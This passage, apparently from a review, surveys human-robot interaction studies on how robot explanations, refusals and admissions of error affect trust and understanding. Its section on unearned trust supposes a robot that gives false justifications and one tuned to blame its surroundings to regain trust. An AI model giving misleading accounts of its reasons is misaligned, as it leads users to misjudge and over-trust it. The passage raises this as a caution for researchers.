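Participants without explanations in the 2022 study were also asked what they would have liked to know. Of their answers, 16% were about which requirements conflicted, and another 14% were about the rules of the problem itself, such as whether a truck could go back the way it came. A list of conflict sets doesn't answer questions about the rules, which may be more urgent for a newcomer than questions about conflicts.

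Conflict sets can also be hard to understand. In the earlier version of the study, three people weren't sure whether meeting one requirement would rule out only one of the others in the set or all of them. The paper's answer is "all", which is true only in the sense that the requirements in the set can't all be met together. An operator who misunderstood this might drop two requirements when dropping one would be enough.

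### Assigned priorities and absent experts

In all four experiments, the researchers told participants what to aim for. They had a good reason, because the value of different people's plans can be compared only if everyone has the same aims. Eifler and colleagues also argue that participants had to understand the conflicts to score well.

But once the points are fixed, an ordinary planner can find the best plan without a person's help. Conflict explanations are meant for people who, like the nurse, have no such points and settle their priorities as they learn what each requirement rules out. An experiment could study this by having people plan their own afternoons with or without explanations, then asking them a week later whether they followed the plan and whether they regretted what they left out.

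The participants were also paid volunteers from the websites Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Eifler and colleagues say that experts are notoriously hard to recruit for basic research. They considered NASA employees the perfect participants for the rover problem, and one co-author worked at NASA, but they could not recruit them for administrative reasons. Fouilhé and colleagues took their list of questions from future users of a planning system, but they too ran their experiment with lay people.

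Results with professional planners could be better or worse. Fouilhé and colleagues suspect that experts would ask more complex questions and so get more out of a conversational system. Experts also have more patience with a problem that is part of their job, whereas half of the participants in the 2022 study had stopped within about 12 minutes. But someone who plans for the same rover every day may already know most of its conflicts. Explanations might then help her mainly when something changes, such as when a battery starts to fail or a new instrument is added, and an experiment with a single fixed problem would not include such changes.

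## What have studies of robots and their users found?

A robot can answer "Why did you do that?" with a cause or a justification. A cause is something that led to the behaviour, such as "my sensor detected a person". A justification is a reason why the behaviour was right, such as "I must keep people safe". The delivery robot's explanation of its detour included both a cause, the visitor in the lobby, and a justification, the nurse's instruction to keep its distance. But a good justification need not be what caused the behaviour. The robot that avoided the lobby because of the lobby's floor could give the same justification.

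Most experiments on this subject measure how an explanation changes people's opinion of the robot. Malle and Phillips (2023) studied robots in moral dilemmas, where acting and failing to act might both break a norm. According to the summary of their results in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), robots that justified their choice by citing a norm kept people's trust and received less blame, while robots that gave a correct causal explanation did not.

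Hanson and colleagues compared norms with a robot's own limits as reasons for refusing a request. They showed 97 Americans videos in which someone asks a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty or full of water or hot coffee. The robot is also clumsy, so it might well miss. Each participant watched three requests and chose a favourite from four refusals for each.

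| Reason given in the refusal | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| it would be wrong | 132 |
| it would be wrong, and I might fail | 126 |
| I might fail | 13 |
| none | 20 |

About 89% of the choices included the norm, with little difference between an empty cup and hot coffee. The researchers had described the robot's limits beforehand, so participants had less need to hear about them.

People split almost evenly over whether the robot should give both reasons, but the choice matters to anyone who will act on the answer. If the robot mentions only its poor aim, it implies that it would throw the coffee if its aim were better. If it mentions only the norm, it implies that it is able to throw. The nurse had a similar problem when a visitor and a wet floor each ruled out the lobby. The participants' preferences don't show which refusal would be more useful to her, because none of them had to predict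 or change what the robot would do.

Kasenberg and colleagues asked people about their shop robot's rule-citing answers. The type of explanation accounted for about 12% of the variation in how far people trusted the robot to obey norms "in a principled way". People trusted the full version significantly more than one of two comparison versions (*p* = 0.004), but the difference from the other was not quite significant (*p* = 0.06).

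Citing a norm doesn't always help. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* compared five kinds of reason for morally ambiguous behaviour, including that it was good, logical or normal. When people saw the robot on video, the reason made no significant difference. When the robot was in the room, people held it less responsible if it appealed to what is normal, but only for behaviour that concerned liberty and oppression. The appeal did not make them trust the robot more. People who would have explained the behaviour differently preferred to keep further away from the robot. This is some evidence of how listeners react when they disagree, though they disagreed with the kind of reason and not necessarily with the choice.

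### Four ways to refuse

Wen, Han and Williams, in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, looked more closely at how much of a rule a robot should cite. Their program stores rules that apply to a particular relationship in a particular situation. One forbids a teacher to give a student answers during an exam. If a student asks the robot for an answer, the program can build four refusals from this rule:

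- I can't give you the answer.
- I can't, because you are taking an exam.
- I can't, because you are my student and a good teacher doesn't give students answers.
- I can't, for both of these reasons.

The researchers filmed robots in four roles and showed each of 120 participants four videos, covering each role and each type of refusal once. A Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. The Bayes factor was about 144 million for the effect of the type of refusal on trust in the robot's capability, and about 45 billion for its effect on people's confidence that they understood the robot.

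These figures measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. They also largely reflect the unsurprising result that refusals without a reason did much worse than the others. More interestingly, the best reason depended on the robot's role.

| Robot's role | Request | Refusals that earned the most trust in reliability and capability |
|---|---|---|
| subordinate | give its supervisor, Riley, an order | those that mention the role |
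| teacher | give a student an exam answer | those that mention the exam |
| teammate | fetch a toolbox that a colleague is using | any with a reason |
| friend | hide a meeting from a friend | no clear difference |

Each role was paired with only one request, so the requests may explain some of the pattern. Wen and colleagues point out that the subordinate's situational reason was that it was at work. That explains little to someone who doesn't know that Riley is its supervisor.

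The teacher's appeal to its role has a different weakness, because it implies that a robot that wasn't the teacher could hand over the answers. Wen and colleagues warn that listeners may draw such conclusions. In their example, if a robot refuses to steal because the trip would be noisy during quiet hours, it may seem to approve of stealing at other times.

### When the robot puts something else first

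A robot may follow a legitimate priority at the expense of the person who hears its explanation. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, with 44 students on simulated military missions. Each student followed a virtual partner whose job was to detect explosives. The partner was a robot for half the students and a human soldier for the rest. Partway through each mission, something exploded a few metres ahead. The partner later explained either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the danger or that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Every student did one mission with each explanation.

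The students rated the partner from 1 to 5 on ability, benevolence (whether it had their interests at heart) and integrity (whether it held to acceptable principles).

| Quality | Explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ability | error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| ability | choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| benevolence | error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
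| benevolence | choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| integrity | error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| integrity | choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Admitting an error improved all three ratings. Explaining a choice improved only the ability rating, and the benevolence rating fell further. The ratings changed over time in substantially different ways in the two cases (η² = 0.17, where η² measures effect size from 0 to 1). The students also liked the partner less when it had made a choice (η² = 0.35). Whether the partner was a robot or a human made no significant difference.

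The choice explanation closely resembles a requirement-based one, since the students' instructions were to search quickly as well as thoroughly and the partner cited speed. The students still held the choice against the partner, which seems reasonable because they had learned that it would put time ahead of their safety. If the delivery robot told the nurse that it had brushed past a visitor to meet her deadline, she should trust it less around visitors until she changed its priorities.

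Admitting an error raised the partner's rating for ability, which is harder to justify, because a partner whose sensor is too weak to detect one explosive may well miss the next. Some students seem to have blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it.

The wording may also have favoured the error explanation, which included "I failed to advise you correctly". Kox and colleagues note that this is close to an apology, and the choice explanation had no equivalent. Every group received an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from time passing without another explosion.

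*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) included a group that received no real reason for a robot's refusal to help. The study's 38 participants fought fires in a computer game alongside the robot, which at one point declined to come and help for 30 seconds. Half received the message "I'm busy," and the others learned that the robot first had to help someone leave the building.

| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
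|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| helping someone leave | 8.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

Trust fell sharply in both groups and partly recovered even without a reason. By the end it was significantly higher among people who had been given one (*p* = 0.026). A longer questionnaire, completed before and after the game, gives less support. Trust fell by 6.4 points in one group and 5.8 in the other, on a scale of about 100. These falls are too similar to be evidence that giving a reason helped, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the 6.4-point fall was statistically significant.

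The robots in both experiments put something else ahead of their human partner. Webb and colleagues' robot cited a stranger's safety and regained nearly all the lost trust, while Kox and colleagues' robot cited speed and lost more goodwill. The experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but people probably care which requirement a robot puts first, not only whether it names one.

### Surprise, length and detail

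Before Wang and colleagues designed the kitchen robot that explains only unexpected actions, they surveyed 33 students and academics about when they would want an explanation. Participants saw a picture of the kitchen and read about household tasks in which the robot did something odd. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). That interval is probably too narrow, because the 120 answers analysed came from only 33 people.

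Participants also rated the usefulness of six explanations in each scenario.

| Content of the explanation | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| the circumstances that mattered | 4.4 |
| the same, plus an unnecessary step | 4.1 |
| many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.9 |
| many of its current intentions | 3.3 |
| its overall goal | 1.6 |
| a single action | 1.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a robot should briefly state the intention behind a surprising action and the circumstances that led to it. The low rating for the overall goal suggests that citing a requirement alone may not explain enough. A user who asked for a clean kitchen learns nothing from "because you want a clean kitchen". Similarly, if the delivery robot says only "you told me to stay a metre from people", the nurse has to guess that somebody was standing in the lobby. However, the survey did not test explanations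 that cite requirements, and these could inform a user who had forgotten the requirement.

People seem to want an explanation when a robot fails, however it behaves. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched videos of a Baxter robot failing to hand over a cup. People wanted an explanation in all six versions, which differed in how the robot moved and whether it shook its head, but its movements affected what they wanted to know. For example, when the robot shook its head without moving its arm, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed.

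More explanation can also be worse than less. Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations of what the machine did, another read contrastive explanations, which covered only why it had not done something else, and the rest read no explanation.

Contrastive explanations are shorter than full ones, and the difference grows with the complexity of the agent. Across 1,000 randomly generated agents, full explanations could contain far more than ten reasons, but the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length. People who read contrastive explanations also trusted the machines more. Their median trust ratings were 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 among people who read full explanations.

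The group without explanations gave medians of 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from those of either other group. But in two of the six scenarios, people without an explanation were significantly more confident that the machine had done the right thing than people with a full one. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. Because he considers these machines trustworthy, he counts the lower confidence as a drawback. Lower confidence would have been useful if a machine had been making a mistake.

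People preferred the shorter, contrastive explanations in two scenarios and the full ones in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, a robot flipped a pancake. The contrastive explanation covered why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip, so anyone who wondered why the robot flipped it at that moment got no answer. Winikoff therefore suggests letting users name the alternative they have in mind, as the nurse does when she asks "Why not the lobby?"

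### Explaining a failure before it happens

Some failures are predictable. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) worked with a wheeled, one-armed Fetch robot that picks a screw out of a bin and places it in a tray of parts. The robot is controlled by a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of steps, such as detecting the screw and then picking it up, in which the program registers when a step fails.

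On its own, the tree can report a step's failure only after it happens. LeMasurier and colleagues added checks on each step's assumptions, for instance that the screw is still where the camera located it. If a check fails, the robot can announce that a later step won't work and give the broken assumption as the reason.

In the experiment, 186 people each watched three videos in which someone interfered with the real robot's task. In one video, the robot reported only that it could not finish. In another, it named the failed step afterwards, and in the third, it named the broken assumption in advance. Participants then chose what had gone wrong from a list.

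| Actual problem | Correct, no reason given | Correct, failed step named afterwards | Correct, broken assumption named in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| the bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| someone had moved the bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| the tray was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

This matters more to a co-worker than how much she trusts the robot, because she needs to know whether to refill the bin or move it. Trust also rose, from 3.7 out of 7 when the robot gave no reason to 4.1 when it named the failed step and 4.5 when it named the broken assumption. Of the 186 participants, 127 liked the last version best.

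The experiment can't show that speaking earlier helped, because the early explanations were also more specific. Participants seem to have had trouble separating timing from content. The robot spoke at the same point whether it gave no reason or named the failed step, but they rated its timing as more appropriate when it named the step (4.4 versus 3.8 out of 7).

Naming the failed step could also mislead people. When the bin was empty, the robot reported that it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. That was true, but 52% of people concluded that the bin contained screws that the robot had failed to see. Only 5% made this mistake when the robot gave no reason. Across all three problems, people still trusted the robot more and were more confident in their diagnoses when it named the failed step.

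### Real robots, videos and text

The studies differ in what they measured and in how people encountered the robot.

| Study | People | How they encountered the robot | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and colleagues | 97 | video | liking |
| Wen and colleagues | 120 | video | trust, feeling of understanding |
| Kox and colleagues | 44 | virtual character | trust, liking |
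| Webb and colleagues | 38 | computer game | trust |
| Wang and colleagues | 33 | picture and text | demand for explanations, rated usefulness |
| Winikoff | 104 | text | liking, trust, feeling of understanding |
| LeMasurier and colleagues | 186 | video | liking, trust, correct diagnosis |
| *Framing Effects* | not compared here | video, then a robot in the room | blame, trust, preferred distance |

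Only one of these studies put people in a room with a robot, and it was one of those in which explanations had little effect. In Kox and colleagues' experiment, a researcher next door controlled the partner that seemed autonomous. None of the studies in the table had people predict the robot's next action or correct its behaviour. The closest task was diagnosing a fault, which is the first step towards fixing it.

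Higher ratings can also have other causes. In an online study for *REX* (2024), people were more satisfied with a robot, and trusted it more, when it worked around a problem and explained itself than when it did nothing. The workaround alone could account for the higher ratings. *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022) kept the task more similar by having two simulated robots play a board game, one explaining its moves and the other only announcing them. People found the robot that explained its moves more lively and human-like, but no more competent, intelligent, likeable or safe.

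### Trust that a robot hasn't earned

If citing a rule raises trust in a robot, it can do so even when the robot doesn't follow the rule. In the firefighting game, the robot was helping someone out of the building, but the player couldn't see this. A robot that got stuck behind a door and sent the same message would probably have regained as much trust.

A false justification can do more damage than a false sensor report. If a robot says "I detected a person in the lobby", the nurse can go and look, because the report is about one place at one time. If it says "I keep a metre from people because you told me to", she can also use that to predict how it will behave tomorrow and in other corridors. After hearing this every day from the robot that prefers smooth floors, she may send it through a crowded ward without supervision.

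Designers who choose explanations by their effect on trust could make this worse. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then gave one of several explanations. The robot regained the most trust when it blamed outside circumstances and the least when it admitted a failure of integrity. A robot tuned to recover trust would learn to blame its surroundings even when they weren't the cause.

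Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested how people respond to wrong explanations. In a simulation, 232 people judged a self-driving car that always drove the same way but explained its driving accurately, with some errors or with more serious ones. Average comfort in relying on the car fell from 4.6 to 3.5 and then 2.7, according to *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025). People even rated the car's driving ability lower when the explanations were wrong. So they don't accept every explanation, at least when they can compare it with what they see on the road. The nurse can't make that comparison if she is upstairs when the robot chooses its route.

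When people can't check an explanation, they may judge it by whether it sounds plausible. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) showed 292 people a picture of a human or a Nao robot with a box of cookies. The text said that the cookies were left over from a meal with friends, and some people read that they would also get $2 for eating one. Most people found the story implausible from a robot. Its average plausibility rating was 2.8 out of 7, compared with 5.5 from a human. Those who found it more plausible trusted the speaker more, suspected fewer bad intentions and were more likely to accept the cookie. Lebrun and colleagues measured plausibility but didn't vary it, so people already inclined to trust robots may simply have been readier to believe the story.

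People may also side with a robot against a human. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) presented a family healthcare robot whose information contradicted a person's memory. Participants most often assumed that the person had misremembered or overlooked something. The study found signs of excessive trust whether the robot revealed a little or a lot about how it had reached its conclusion.

Research on other AI systems has had similar results. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the AI was wrong, they performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people shown an AI's suggestion with an explanation switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 48% of the time, and from a right answer to its wrong one 34%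 of the time.

Testing whether cited rules cause the same problem would require robots that deserve different amounts of trust. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) compared such robots, though none of them cited rules. People worked with a robot that scouted locations for threats and reported whether each was safe. One version was always right, and another had a faulty camera and missed threats that only a camera could detect. Some robots also said how confident they were, some reported what two or three of their sensors had detected, and some gave no explanation. Among people who worked with the faulty robot, those who received better explanations tended to make better decisions. People can compare a report of what each sensor detected with the verdict "safe", but "I must keep you safe" would sound equally convincing from either robot.
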